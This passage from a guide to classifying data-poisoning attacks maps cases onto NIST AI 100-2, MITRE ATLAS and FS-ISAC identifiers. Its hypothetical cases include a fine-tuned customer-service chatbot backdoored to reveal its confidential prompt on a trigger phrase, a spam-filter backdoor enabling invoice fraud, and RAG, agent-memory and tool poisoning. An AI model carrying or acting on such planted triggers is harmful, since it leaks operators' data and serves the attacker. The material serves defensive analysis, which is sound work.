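| Testing data control | The attacker can alter inputs to the finished model | Yes | Not listed |
| Label limit | The attacker can't choose the labels of poisoned samples | Yes | Not listed |
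| Source code control | The attacker can modify the training code or its libraries | Yes | Not listed |
| Resource control | The attacker can alter documents or web pages that the model reads while running | Not listed | Yes |

"Label limit" is an odd entry because it is a restriction, not a capability. It is also easy to misjudge from the data alone, because an employee with full access to a dataset might leave the labels correct to avoid attention. The poisoned samples would then look just like those of an outsider who couldn't change the labels. Only the outsider's attack meets NIST's definition of clean-label poisoning, so an investigator has to find out who could edit the labels.

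Knowledge is white-box, gray-box or black-box. It doesn't affect the identifier of any poisoning attack, so the record has to state it separately.

### How the numbers work

Two-digit identifiers stand for goals: NISTAML.01 is availability, .02 integrity, .03 privacy and .04 misuse. The exception is .05 (supply chain attacks), which describes how an attack reaches the victim. Three-digit identifiers stand for classes of attack.

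An attack keeps its number when the index lists it under a second goal, so .013 does not always fall under .01. For predictive AI, clean-label poisoning (.012) appears under both availability and integrity. For generative AI, .013 appears under both of those goals, and backdoor poisoning (.023) appears under integrity and privacy.

Suppose an organisation has recorded ten attacks on generative AI as .013, but only four damaged availability and the other six damaged integrity. If its software sorts them by their first two digits, it will report all ten as availability attacks. Writing both identifiers, such as ".02, .013", avoids this mistake.

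### Coding a case

1. Confirm that the attack took place during training, and decide whether the system is predictive or generative.
2. Choose the two-digit identifier for the attacker's goal. If a supplier delivered a poisoned model, use .05 and state the goal as well.
3. Choose the three-digit identifier from the table below, according to what the attacker controlled and whether the attack needs a trigger.
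4. Write down the capabilities, the attacker's knowledge and the edition of the taxonomy.

| Attack | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data worsens the model in general, and the attacker controls the labels | .01, .013 | .01, .013 |
| Poisoned data worsens the model in general, but someone else assigns the labels | .01, .012 | .01, .013 |
| Poisoned data changes the output on chosen inputs | .02, .024 | .02, .024 |
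| Poisoned data plants a trigger, and the attacker controls the labels | .02, .023 | .02, .023 |
| Poisoned data plants a trigger, but someone else assigns the labels | .02, .021 | .02, .023 |
| Poisoned data plants a trigger that makes the model leak private information | No entry | .03, .023 |
| The attacker changes the model directly to worsen it in general | .01, .011 | No separate entry |
| The attacker changes the model directly to cause particular errors | .02, .026 | No separate entry |
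| A supplier delivers a poisoned model | .05, .051 | .05, .051 |

The generative AI half of the index has no identifiers for clean-label attacks. This makes sense for pre-training text, which has no labels, but less sense for preference data, where a rater's choice serves as a label.

### Where predictive cases go wrong

One problem with .013 is that it is named "Data Poisoning" in the index but "Availability Poisoning" in the heading of the section that describes it. The second name is more accurate for predictive AI, because targeted and backdoor attacks have their own identifiers.

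Two careful people can code the dictionary attack on SpamBayes differently. Vassilev and colleagues discuss it in the section labelled .013, but .012 also fits because the attack had clean labels. The narrower identifier, .012, is better because it records that the attacker didn't control the labels. A count of availability attacks should include both identifiers.

Targeted attacks with clean labels, such as the one in *Poison Frogs!*, fit both .024 and the integrity entry for .012. The first identifier should be .024, since it shows that the attacker chose particular inputs, and .012 can follow as a note about the labels. Backdoor attacks with clean labels have their own identifier, .021, so they don't need two.

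Of the three identifiers for model poisoning, .011 and .026 differ by the attacker's goal, while .051 depends on who delivered the model. If a hospital in a federated learning project sends false updates that make the shared model useless, the code is .01, .011. If its updates make the model misread one kind of scan, the code is .02, .026. If a company sells a ready-made classifier with a hidden trigger, the code is .05, .051, and the record should add .02 to show the goal.

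BadNets could reasonably be assigned either .023 or .051. Vassilev and colleagues describe it as backdoor poisoning (.023), but in the original experiments the attacker delivered a finished network, which suggests .051. A record that includes both identifiers will be easier to find.

Sponge poisoning, which slows a model down, has no exact match among the NIST identifiers. NIST assigns .014 to energy-latency attacks, but these need only query access to a finished model. Sponge poisoning causes the slowdown through training data, which makes it an availability attack by poisoning, so .01, .013 is closer.

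### Generative AI and the supply chain

Vassilev and colleagues discuss data poisoning of generative AI in section 3.2, on supply chain attacks. Developers need so much data that they depend on outsiders for much of it. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that training a 520-billion-parameter model efficiently may take 11 trillion tokens. Section 3.2 covers only attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. It excludes ordinary security holes in third-party plugins, which are also supply chain risks but belong to conventional cybersecurity.

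The section covers poisoning in pre-training, instruction tuning and preference training. One of its examples is a coding assistant that deliberately suggests insecure code.

In section 3.2, the part about data poisoning has no identifier, while the part about model poisoning has .051, the only attack class that the index lists under supply chain attacks. A reader who starts there could therefore assign .051 to poisoned web pages. This would be wrong because the attacker supplied data and the developer trained the model. The correct identifier is .013, .023 or .024, with .05 added if the record needs to show that the data came from a third party.

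Under integrity, .013 is useful for attacks that are neither targeted nor triggered. The insecure coding assistant is an example if it suggests insecure code whatever the task. This violates integrity because the attacker gets the output they want, but it involves no trigger or chosen request. If the assistant did this only for login pages, .024 would be more accurate.

The line between .024 and .023 is less clear. Vassilev and colleagues' example of targeted poisoning is a model that summarises badly when a query contains a "trigger word or phrase", but elsewhere they use a trigger to define backdoor poisoning. The simplest rule is to choose .023 if the attacker has to insert the phrase and .024 if ordinary users write it anyway, as with a politician's name. Someone else may follow NIST's example instead, so the record should quote or describe the phrase.

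### Combinations missing from the index

Some documented attacks combine a goal and a method that the index doesn't list together. The gibberish backdoor in the 250-document experiment was meant to violate availability, but the index lists backdoor poisoning only under integrity and privacy. Recording it as .01, .023 describes the attack correctly, provided a note explains that the pair isn't in the index. Using .013 instead would leave out the fact that the attack depends on a trigger.

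Backdoors that make a chatbot comply with harmful requests have the same problem. NIST's diagram of attacks on generative AI includes data poisoning and backdoor poisoning under misuse, but the index lists only prompt injection under misuse. Based on the diagram, .04, .023 is a reasonable code. Fine-tuning circumvention is also in the diagram but has no identifier, so a report can only refer to it by name.

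The entry .037, "Training Data Attacks", is also confusing. The index lists it under privacy, but in the body of the document it marks a general paragraph on training-time attacks, which covers data and model poisoning, not leaks. It is safest to use .037 only where both descriptions apply, as in the attack on a social security number in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*. That attack had no trigger, and the index doesn't list targeted poisoning under privacy, so .03, .037 is the nearest match. The identifier for extracting memorised data from a model that nobody has tampered with is .038.

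### A recruitment model and a chatbot

NIST (2026) uses automated recruitment as an example in a draft outline on securing predictive AI. A model scans applicants' résumés and predicts who will succeed, and the company updates it with the results of later interviews and hires.

Suppose a dishonest staffing agency puts the same unusual phrase in the résumés of its best candidates. The company hires most of them on merit and retrains the model, which learns to associate the phrase with success. The agency then adds the phrase to the résumés of weak candidates.

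In the generative case, a contractor writes example conversations for a company that is fine-tuning a customer service chatbot. In some of them, a customer uses a certain phrase and the chatbot answers by repeating everything in its prompt. Once the chatbot is deployed, the company's software adds confidential notes about discounts to each prompt. The contractor opens a chat and types the phrase, and the chatbot repeats its prompt, including the notes.

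| Dimension | Recruitment model | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Predictive | Generative |
| Stage | Training, when the company updates the model | Training, during fine-tuning |
| Goal | Integrity, .02 | Privacy, .03 |
| Attack class | Clean-label backdoor, .021 | Backdoor poisoning, .023 |
| Capabilities | Training data control, testing data control, label limit | Training data control, query access |
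| Knowledge | Black-box: the agency knows only that the company retrains on its hires | Gray-box: the contractor knows some of the training data but not the parameters |
| Edition | NIST AI 100-2e2025 | NIST AI 100-2e2025 |

Small changes in the facts would change the codes. If the agency had bribed someone to record rejected candidates as successful hires, it would have controlled the labels, and the code would be .023 instead of .021. If it had instead poisoned the data to make the model reject one particular rival without a trigger, the attack class would be .024.

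If the chatbot would repeat its instructions to anyone who worded the request the right way, the contractor would not have needed a backdoor. The attack would then be prompt extraction (NISTAML.035), not poisoning. To tell the two apart, the company could try the phrase on a version of the chatbot fine-tuned without the contractor's examples.

### Earlier and later editions

The previous edition, NIST AI 100-2e2023 by Vassilev and colleagues, came out in January 2024 despite the year in its name. It already used the same five dimensions and divided poisoning into availability, targeted, backdoor and model poisoning. For coding, the main difference is that the older edition has no index of identifiers. An analyst can usually translate an old classification into an identifier, but has to check who controlled the labels before choosing between .013 and .012 or between .023 and .021.

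The section on generative AI has changed more. The 2025 edition replaces "abuse" with "misuse". The 2023 edition's supply chain section has one part on poisoning in general and another on deserialization, the process of loading a saved model from a file, which can run malicious code hidden in the file. The 2025 edition separates data poisoning from model poisoning and has no heading for deserialization. NIST counts malicious code from a supplier as model poisoning, so .051 is the closest identifier for a case listed under deserialization in an older report.

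On 3 June 2025, NIST announced on the web page for the newer edition by Vassilev and colleagues that it had found an error on page x, which contains the predictive half of the index and the beginning of the generative half. The notice refers readers to a list of potential updates for a future revision and doesn't describe the error. NIST had uploaded a corrected PDF on 1 April 2025, but that version changed only the authors' affiliations and the descriptions of the figures. Anyone building software around the index should check the list of updates, because the April file may still contain the error.

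In slides, Vassilev describes the taxonomy as "maintained annually" and mentions a future edition without giving its year. No newer edition seems to have appeared by 20 October 2026, when NIST updated the page for its project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, which still relies on the 2025 edition. NIST renamed the project that day because an executive order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". It left earlier publications unchanged, so "NIST AI 100-2e2025" is still the correct reference.

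### How NIST itself uses the identifiers

The recruitment example comes from the same project, which matches the identifiers to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay is a selection from that catalogue, adapted to a particular kind of system. NIST published the outline of the overlay for predictive AI in January 2026, with eleven example controls.

| Control | Poisoning identifiers |
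|---|---|
| Least privilege (giving people and programs only the access they need) | .011, .013 |
| Baseline configuration | .024, .026 |
| Vulnerability monitoring and scanning | .024, .026 |
| Threat modelling and vulnerability analysis | .013, .05, .051 |
| Detection of unauthorised commands | .026 |

None of the eleven examples has the identifier .012, .021 or .023, so a company that looked up its recruitment backdoor by identifier would find no controls, even though least privilege would make it harder for an insider to alter training data. The entry on system monitoring mentions poisoning and evasion, but its only identifier is .031, for model extraction. NIST also spells the identifiers in two ways, "NIST AML.011" and "NISTAML.024", so a text search for one form will miss the other.

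These are faults in a discussion draft, and NIST says the list of controls is incomplete. It planned to publish a full draft for public comment by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June) and to finish the series in 2027. In October, the January outline was still the version on the project page. Until NIST publishes a fuller version, organisations should choose controls by reading what each control does, and use the identifiers as a rough guide.

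### The limits of a NIST code

The taxonomy is voluntary and states that it creates no legal standard or requirement, although Vassilev's slides call it a "foundational standard". A company can use it to show that it has considered each kind of attack, but giving an incident the correct identifier doesn't show that the company met any legal duty.

The taxonomy is also not exhaustive. Vassilev and colleagues found more than 11,354 papers on adversarial machine learning posted on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024, and chose to cover only common classes of attack. An attack with no suitable identifier may still be real and serious. A plain description marked "no matching identifier" is more useful than a forced match, particularly since NIST has asked for information about new attacks and terms.

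The identifiers also don't measure risk. Vassilev and colleagues define risk by how far an event threatens a system and how severe the result would be, but they don't recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on the application. A backdoor that gets one weak candidate an interview could have the same identifiers, .02 and .021, as one that hides tumours on medical scans. The organisation has to assess likelihood and severity itself and record them separately from the identifiers.

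## Placing an attack in MITRE ATLAS

A NIST identifier covers a whole attack, whereas an ATLAS entry describes one step in it. Someone who publishes a poisoned dataset, waits for a company to train on it and then exploits the resulting model has taken at least three steps, each with its own ATLAS identifier.

### Tactics, techniques and case studies

MITRE publishes ATLAS as a data file. Version 2026.07, from July 2026, has 16 tactics, which are the purposes an attacker may have at a given step. Five of them account for most of a typical poisoning case:

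- Resource Development: preparing accounts, data or tools;
- Initial Access: getting into the victim's system;
- Persistence: keeping a hold on it;
- AI Attack Staging: tailoring the attack to a particular model;
- Impact: doing the damage.

A technique is a way of achieving a tactic, and some techniques serve several. Fooling a model, for example, can count as Initial Access, Defense Evasion or Impact, depending on what the attacker gains from it. Three extra digits mark a sub-technique, so AML.T0018 is "Manipulate AI Model" and AML.T0018.000 is "Poison AI Model", one way of doing it. (NIST's identifiers begin with "NISTAML", but the two numbering systems are unrelated.)

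MITRE also lists mitigations, whose IDs begin with AML.M, and links each to the techniques it may help against. These links don't show how well a mitigation works. For example, "Sanitize Training Data" (AML.M0007) covers any method of finding and removing poisoned samples, including methods that did badly in the tests by Abad and colleagues.

Case studies describe complete attacks, with the attacker, the target and the date. MITRE marks each one as an incident or an exercise. In one exercise, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks tested a malicious network traffic detector they had trained to resemble their own product. The poisoning of VirusTotal, a malware-sharing platform, is an incident. The distinction matters to anyone who cites a case study as proof that criminals use a technique.

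### Maturity labels

Every technique has one of three maturity labels. Broadly, "Feasible" means research has shown the technique can work, "Demonstrated" means someone has shown it working against a realistic system, and "Realized" means a real attacker has used it. The labels describe the evidence for a technique in general, not how likely an attack is or how certain an analyst is about a particular case.

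A technique and its sub-techniques can have different labels. The technique "Manipulate AI Model" is labeled Realized, but its sub-technique "Poison AI Model" is only labeled Demonstrated. The technique also covers malware hidden in model files, which is Realized. Using the technique's label for poisoned models in a risk report would overstate the evidence for them.

### Four entries for poisoned data and models

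| Entry | Tactic | Maturity | Mitigations include |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0020, Training Data Poisoning | Persistence | Realized | AI bill of materials, dataset provenance, red team |
| AML.T0010.002, AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data | Initial Access | Realized | Dataset provenance, red team |
| AML.T0018.000, Poison AI Model | AI Attack Staging, Persistence | Demonstrated | Dataset provenance, red team |
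| AML.T0059, Erode Dataset Integrity | Impact | Demonstrated | Dataset provenance |

An AI bill of materials (AML.M0023) lists everything that went into an AI system, including its datasets. Dataset provenance (AML.M0025) records where each dataset came from and who changed it. A red team (AML.M0035) attacks its own organisation with permission. For AML.T0020, MITRE suggests that the team insert harmless test versions of poisoned records into the data pipeline to see whether anyone catches them.

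AML.T0020 applies to almost every data poisoning case because it covers any manipulation of the data used to train or fine-tune a model. MITRE puts it under Persistence because the effect can outlast the poisoned data. Persistence is a slightly awkward fit for a contractor who wants a filter to block one rival's bid, since he doesn't need a lasting foothold.

AML.T0010.002 describes how bad data reaches the victim, for instance in a public dataset or through an outside labelling service. If an intruder uses a stolen password to alter the company's own records, "Valid Accounts" (AML.T0012) fits that step better. AML.T0010.002 also covers datasets that carry ordinary malware, so it establishes data poisoning only when AML.T0020 is listed with it. The Realized label on AML.T0010.002 could also be based on malware cases.

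AML.T0018.000 overlaps with AML.T0020 because MITRE's definition of a poisoned model includes both a model whose weights an attacker has edited and one trained on poisoned data. The simplest way to choose between them is by who trained the model. AML.T0020 is enough if the victim did, and AML.T0018.000 is the better choice if the attacker did, as in the BadNets experiments. Using both entries would make a single act of tampering look like two.

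AML.T0059 covers damage to a dataset, whether or not anyone trains on it. A vandal who fills a shared collection of medical images with wrong labels may only want researchers to stop trusting it or waste months correcting it. The entry also applies when an artist alters images so that scraping them isn't worth the effort. If a model does train on the data, the record should also list AML.T0020.

### Retrieval stores, agents and tools

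Several other ATLAS entries have "poisoning" in their names but involve no training, so they fall outside data poisoning as defined earlier. An analyst who counts data poisoning entries by searching the file for "poison" will therefore get too high a number.

| Entry | Tactic | Maturity | Mitigations include |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0066, Retrieval Content Crafting | Resource Development | Demonstrated | Guardrails |
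| AML.T0070, RAG Poisoning | Persistence | Demonstrated | Guardrails, red team |
| AML.T0071, False RAG Entry Injection | Defense Evasion | Demonstrated | Guardrails |
| AML.T0080, AI Agent Context Poisoning | Persistence | Demonstrated | Memory hardening, red team |
| AML.T0099, AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | Persistence | Feasible | Guardrails |
| AML.T0110, AI Agent Tool Poisoning | Persistence | Realized | Indirect: tool permissions and human approval, both linked to AML.T0053 |

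Guardrails (AML.M0020) are checks on a generative model's inputs and outputs, such as a filter that rejects retrieved documents containing instructions. Memory hardening (AML.M0031) controls who can change an agent's stored memories and keeps older versions so the operator can restore them.

Writing a false document that a chatbot will find is AML.T0066, and getting it into the retrieval store is AML.T0070. In AML.T0071, the attacker hides a fake search result inside an ordinary document, and the model treats the fake result as a separate source. The operator can't delete the fake result directly because it has no entry of its own in the store.

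AML.T0080 has two sub-techniques, one for an agent's long-term memory and one for a conversation thread. If several colleagues share an agent in one chat channel, a single malicious message can affect the agent's later answers to all of them. MITRE lists memory hardening as a mitigation for the memory sub-technique but not for the thread one.

The two tool entries differ in whether the tool itself is malicious. If an attacker plants a false file among a company's files and an agent's search tool returns it, the tool has worked properly and the case is AML.T0099. If the tool is malicious, the case is AML.T0110. MITRE's example is an email tool that sends the requested message but secretly copies it to the attacker.

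In July 2026 MITRE divided tool poisoning (AML.T0110) by where the malicious content sits. It rates hidden behaviour in a tool's code, like the secret copy, as Realized, misleading tool descriptions as Demonstrated, and poisoned responses from a running tool as Feasible. ATLAS places misleading tool descriptions under tool poisoning, not "agent context poisoning" (AML.T0080), so the latter is narrower than the general term suggested earlier.

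MITRE links restricted permissions (AML.M0028) and human approval (AML.M0029) to the misuse of an agent's tools (AML.T0053), not to tool poisoning itself (AML.T0110). These mitigations limit the damage a poisoned tool does but don't remove the tool. For example, a person who approves each email wouldn't see a secret copy that the tool adds after approval.

AML.T0070 and AML.T0099 can both apply to an attack on an agent that searches an indexed knowledge base through a tool. A record of the attack can list both, as long as they are counted as one attack.

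### What changed in July 2026

MITRE rewrote AML.T0020 on 31 July 2026. The older text is still on D3FEND, a MITRE website about defensive techniques that also carries copies of ATLAS entries. In that version, *Poison Training Data* describes an attacker who changes data or labels to embed a vulnerability, which a trigger later activates. Read literally, this definition covered only backdoor attacks and excluded the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, which had no trigger.

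The new entry, renamed "Training Data Poisoning", covers targeted errors, biased or unsafe behaviour and worse performance as well as backdoors. It also adds the removal of samples and the manipulation of feedback. A rise in AML.T0020 cases after July 2026 could therefore come from the wider definition. However, older cases may not all be backdoors, because analysts may have used the entry for other attack families when nothing else fitted.

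The tactic seems to have changed too. PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that reproduces ATLAS entries, lists the older version under both Persistence and Resource Development, while the July file lists only Persistence. If that copy is accurate, a count of Resource Development techniques will now leave out some poisoning cases that it would have included before.

AML.T0019, *Publish Poisoned Datasets*, is missing from the July ATLAS file, although MITRE's D3FEND still lists it. MITRE most likely merged it into a new technique, *Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts* (AML.T0115), which has a sub-technique for datasets. The old and new definitions both cover publishing a new dataset or a doctored version of an existing one.

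Cross-references support this explanation. MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat information, holds a copy of an older ATLAS entry in which the text on buying expired web domains links to AML.T0019. The same passage in the July file links to AML.T0115.000. Two related entries, *Publish Poisoned Models* and *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool*, have also disappeared from the file, although they remain on MITRE's D3FEND. Both have close equivalents under AML.T0115. The evidence for a merger is strong but indirect, since it comes from comparing entries and not from a statement by MITRE.

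| Older identifier | Likely equivalent in version 2026.07 |
|---|---|
| AML.T0019, Publish Poisoned Datasets | AML.T0115.000 |
| AML.T0058, Publish Poisoned Models | AML.T0115.001 |
| AML.T0104, Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool | AML.T0115.002 |

On D3FEND, the wording of MITRE's other poisoning entries (*Data*, *Poison AI Model* and *Erode Dataset Integrity*) matches the July file, so older records can keep those identifiers. The entry on data supply chains still uses the former name of AML.T0020, so searching by number is safer.

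MITRE added or revised entries every month from March to July 2026, so there may already be a version later than 2026.07. An analyst should check for one before classifying a case and record the version number used. The version number is more reliable than the date at the top of the file, which is still 27 May 2026 although some entries are two months newer.

### A chain for one case

A hypothetical attack shows how the entries fit together. A fraudster wants a company's spam filter to let through his fake invoices. He downloads a public collection of labelled emails, adds scam invoices that contain an odd phrase, and labels them "legitimate". He then uploads the altered collection under almost the same name as the original. A developer at the company downloads it by mistake and trains the filter on it. Months later, the fraudster emails a fake invoice containing the phrase, the filter lets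 it through, and the accounts department pays it.

| What happened | Technique | Tactic | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fraudster downloads the original dataset | AML.T0002.000, Acquire Public AI Artifacts: Datasets | Resource Development | Demonstrated |
| He gives his version a misleading name | AML.T0074, Masquerading | Defense Evasion | Realized |
| He uploads it | AML.T0115.000, Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets | Resource Development | Demonstrated |
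| The developer downloads it | AML.T0010.002, AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data | Initial Access | Realized |
| The filter learns from it | AML.T0020, Training Data Poisoning | Persistence | Realized |
| The fraudster puts the phrase in an invoice | AML.T0043.004, Insert Backdoor Trigger | AI Attack Staging | Demonstrated |
| The filter lets the invoice through | AML.T0015, Evade AI Model | Defense Evasion | Realized |
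| The company pays | AML.T0048.000, External Harms: Financial Harm | Impact | Realized |

The chain contains both poisoning and evasion. In ATLAS the two can be successive steps in one attack, so a record that lists the evasion technique AML.T0015 may also involve data poisoning.

The order of events also differs from MITRE's order of tactics. MITRE lists Defense Evasion well after Initial Access, but here the misleading name came first. An analyst should list the steps in the order they happened and shouldn't invent a step to fill a gap in the list of tactics.

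The company will have better evidence for some rows than others. It can find the downloaded file and the paid invoice, but it may only be able to infer that the fraudster started from the original dataset. Marking each row as "observed" or "inferred" would keep anyone who copies the record from presenting a guess as a fact.

A chain helps with choosing defences because each step offers a different chance to stop the attack. Provenance records might have shown that the dataset came from an unfamiliar account. Checking the file's hash (AML.M0014) would have helped only if the developer had compared it with the original publisher's, because the fraudster could have posted a correct hash for his own version. An independent check of the invoice would have prevented the payment even if every technical defence had failed.

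The eight rows still describe one attack. A company that recorded five such cases and counted every row would report 40 techniques, which sounds much worse than five frauds. Counting the cases that contain AML.T0020 would give the right number of data poisoning attacks.

### What ATLAS loses by not separating the families

Untargeted, targeted and backdoor attacks all fall under AML.T0020. If the fraudster had instead poisoned the dataset so that one particular invoice would get through without the phrase, the chain would have no entry for the trigger, but its first five rows would be the same. They would also be the same if he had only wanted to make the filter useless. In that case the last step might be "Erode AI Model Integrity" (AML.T0031), although MITRE's description of it refers to adversarial inputs and doesn't mention training data.

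The other steps in the chain can sometimes reveal the attack's family. AML.T0043.004 points to a backdoor, but its absence proves little, because the company may have found the poisoned data before anyone used the trigger. MITRE lists this sub-technique only for predictive AI. For a chatbot with a backdoor, an analyst could still use it and note the mismatch, which would be clearer than leaving the step out.

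The shared entry makes the maturity label less informative too. AML.T0020 is Realized, but a real attack from any one family would justify that label. Inserting a trigger is only Demonstrated, which suggests that MITRE had no confirmed case of a criminal using one against a predictive model. A manager who saw "Realized" next to a report about a hidden backdoor could easily think MITRE had confirmed such a case.

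MITRE also links its mitigations to the shared entry, even though the most useful checks differ between attack families. "Validate AI Model" (AML.M0008), for example, includes both testing for triggers and watching for data drift, but a reader has to know the attack's family to decide which matters more.

There is a reasonable case for a single entry. Controls on who can change training data are much the same for all three families, and an investigator who finds tampered samples would often have to guess the attacker's motive to choose between separate entries. MITRE does divide tool poisoning, but by the location of the malicious content, which an investigator can usually find by examining the tool.

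But when the family is known, leaving it out of the record discards information the company already has. The company can add the family and the NIST identifier to the ATLAS one. For the invoice fraud, where the attacker chose the labels, the entry would be "AML.T0020, backdoor, NISTAML.023". A company that had written only "AML.T0020" on ten cases would have to reopen all ten files to find out how many were backdoors.

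## Using the FS-ISAC taxonomy in a financial firm

FS-ISAC's taxonomy gives each main threat a risk rating and a list of security controls, and points to matching entries in ATLAS and other catalogues. It has no identifiers of its own. NIST and ATLAS both give each attack an identifier, but neither rates how serious the attack is likely to be for a bank.

FS-ISAC published the taxonomy, *Adversarial AI Frameworks*, in February 2024, with contributors from American Express, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. The paper aims to provide a standard vocabulary for threats to generative AI in finance and uses large language models as its main example. It borrows heavily from NIST's 2023 edition, including the definitions of availability and targeted poisoning.

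### The poisoning branch

The branch consists of three lists, and a complete record needs an entry from each.

| List | Entry | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Attack target | Pre-training data poisoning | Changing the pre-training data, which affects all the model's output |
| Attack target | Fine-tuning data poisoning | Changing the fine-tuning data, which affects output for the model's particular use |
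| Attack target | Model poisoning | Changing a trained model to add malicious functions, or supplying one that contains malicious code |
| Attack type | Availability attack | Corrupting the whole model, so that its accuracy falls considerably |
| Attack type | Backdoor poisoning | Adding mislabelled or manipulated data with a trigger, so that the model misclassifies anything containing the trigger |
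| Attack type | Targeted poisoning | Changing the data so that only certain outputs go wrong |
| Attack type | Subpopulation poisoning | Doing the same to groups of inputs with similar features |
| Attack type | Model inversion | Querying a model to infer sensitive information about its training data |
| Attacker knowledge | Black, gray or white box | No, limited or full knowledge of the model, its parameters and its training data |

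The first definition is too strong, because a targeted attack on pre-training data affects only certain outputs. "All output" better describes the most that poisoning pre-training data could affect.

In this branch of the FS-ISAC taxonomy, "label poisoning" means both a way of tampering with pre-training or fine-tuning data, listed alongside data removal, and backdoor poisoning. An employee who flips fraud labels at random has poisoned labels without planting a backdoor, so a report should describe what happened to the labels instead of using the term.

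FS-ISAC's *Combating Threats and Reducing Risks Posed by AI* (2024), a companion paper from the same month, defines a poisoning attack more narrowly, as injecting malicious or misleading data into a training set. A tampered model file therefore counts as poisoning under the taxonomy but not under this definition. Writing "data poisoning" or "model poisoning" in full avoids this ambiguity.

### Model inversion is in the wrong place

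FS-ISAC lists model inversion among the poisoning types, probably by mistake. Model inversion is a privacy attack on a trained model and doesn't change what the model has learned. FS-ISAC gives almost the same definition under privacy leakage, and the companion paper groups model inversion with other integrity and privacy attacks.

Poisoning can make a model leak more, as in the attack on a social security number described earlier, where the attacker first altered the training data. This could justify the placement, but FS-ISAC's definition of model inversion mentions only queries.

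Classifying model inversion as data poisoning could lead a bank to choose the wrong controls. Vetting data sources won't stop someone from querying a model that is already running. Controls for privacy leakage are more useful, such as keeping personal data out of fine-tuning sets and adding noise through differential privacy. Model inversion therefore belongs under privacy leakage in a bank's records.

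### The row that links poisoning to controls

Tables later in the document link each threat to a weakness, controls and an "inherent" risk, meaning the risk before a firm applies any controls. The row for training data poisoning lists AML.T0020 in ATLAS, LLM03 in OWASP's list and CAPEC-184, the entry on software integrity attacks in a catalogue of attack patterns.

The FS-ISAC taxonomy assigns data poisoning to CWE-1039, an entry in a standard list of software weaknesses. That entry covers systems that can't handle inputs altered to fool them, which describes evasion better than poisoning. If an outsider got into a bank's training records because nobody had restricted access, CWE-284 (improper access control), which FS-ISAC uses for model theft, would be more accurate.

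Three of the six controls deal with who can supply or change the data: limiting access to external sources, vetting those sources and restricting access to fine-tuning sets. The other three, credited to NIST, are performance monitoring, data sanitisation and robust training.

FS-ISAC rates the risk of data poisoning as "low" for language models from an outside provider and "medium" for fine-tuned ones. Its reason for the "low" rating is that detecting poisoning in an outside provider's model may be computationally infeasible. That is a strange reason, because an attack is more worrying if nobody can detect it. The entry cites *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, in which the attacker runs the training, so the evidence is about model poisoning rather than data poisoning. FS-ISAC may have meant that a bank can do little about the problem, but then the risk left after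 controls would still be high.

### Where else poisoning appears

| Threat in the tables | Connection with poisoning | Inherent risk | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data poisoning | The threat itself | Low or medium | Data access, vetting, monitoring, sanitisation, robust training |
| Software supply chain compromise | Open-source models may bring poisoned datasets | High | Inventory of components, cryptographic hashes |
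| Model denial of service | Poisoning can make a model partly or wholly unusable | Medium | Limits on use, monitoring of computing resources |
| Evasion | Carries the poisoning identifiers AML.T0020 and LLM03 | Medium | Adversarial training, added noise, hashes |

Suppose a bank downloads an open-source language model whose developer unknowingly trained it on poisoned web pages. The same attack is low risk in the first row and high risk in the second.

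The bank should base the main entry on what the attacker altered, which here is the training data. It can add "supply chain" to show how the poisoning arrived, and "denial of service" if the model became unusable, but should still count these as one attack. The supply chain controls are also worth using. Monitoring computing resources might reveal poisoning that slows the model down, but usage limits won't repair a poisoned model.

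The bank should then make its own risk rating using FS-ISAC's matrix of likelihood and exposure. FS-ISAC leaves each firm to decide how much risk to accept. The bank should also be careful when searching for AML.T0020, because the results will include the evasion row, where the attacker may never have touched the training data.

### A fraud model retrained on manipulated transactions

A bank might retrain its fraud model every month and label a transfer legitimate if no customer disputes it within 60 days. A criminal ring could then move money between its own accounts in a pattern that resembles thefts it plans to commit later. Nobody would dispute these transfers, so the model would learn that the pattern is safe.

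This is subpopulation poisoning, because the ring wants the model to miss a group of similar thefts. It is a gray-box attack, because the ring knows some of the training data but not the model. The attack target is harder to record because the three options suit generative AI, and a fraud model that the bank trains from scratch has neither pre-training nor fine-tuning data in that sense. Recording the target as "training data of a predictive model" is clearer than choosing an option that doesn't fit.

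The six controls vary in how much they would help.

| Control | Effect in this case |
|---|---|
| Limit access to external data sources | Little, because the data comes from the bank's own payment system |
| Vet external data sources | Little, for the same reason |
| Restrict access to training data | None against the ring, but it could stop an employee from changing labels |
| Monitor performance | Useful if the bank measures groups of transfers separately |
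| Sanitise the data | Useful if the bank looks for linked accounts as well as odd transfers |
| Use robust training | Useful if the bank divides the data by customer |

Suppose the bank's test set contains 2,000 thefts, of which the model used to catch 1,700, or 85%. Forty of them follow the ring's pattern. The model used to catch 34 of those and now catches 4. Its overall catch rate has fallen only slightly:

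(1,700 − 30) ÷ 2,000 = 83.5%

Within the group, it has fallen from 85% to 10%.

For robust training, the bank could use the majority vote described earlier, with each model trained on a separate group of customers. A ring with three accounts could then corrupt at most three models, however many transfers it made. If the bank divided the data by transfer instead, every model could be exposed to the ring's transfers.

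Data governance fills some of the gaps in the list. FS-ISAC's *More Opportunity, Less Risk* (2025) recommends keeping records of where data came from and how the firm has used it. It also warns that approval for one use doesn't cover others. The bank may have approved "undisputed" as a label for monthly accounts without asking whether it was reliable enough to train a fraud model.

Those records would show which versions of the model were trained on the ring's transfers. The bank could go back to an earlier version while it retrained the model without those transfers. As FS-ISAC notes in the companion paper, the bank would still have to retrain the model even if it deleted the transfers from the database.

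### A newer taxonomy of financial attacks

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, cover the fraud, credit and trading models that FS-ISAC largely leaves out. They divide attacks into seventeen subtypes, S1 to S17. Only the first three are data poisoning:

- S1, label-level: the attacker changes labels;
- S2, feature-level: the attacker changes other details and leaves the labels alone;
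- S3, instance-level: the attacker adds malicious samples.

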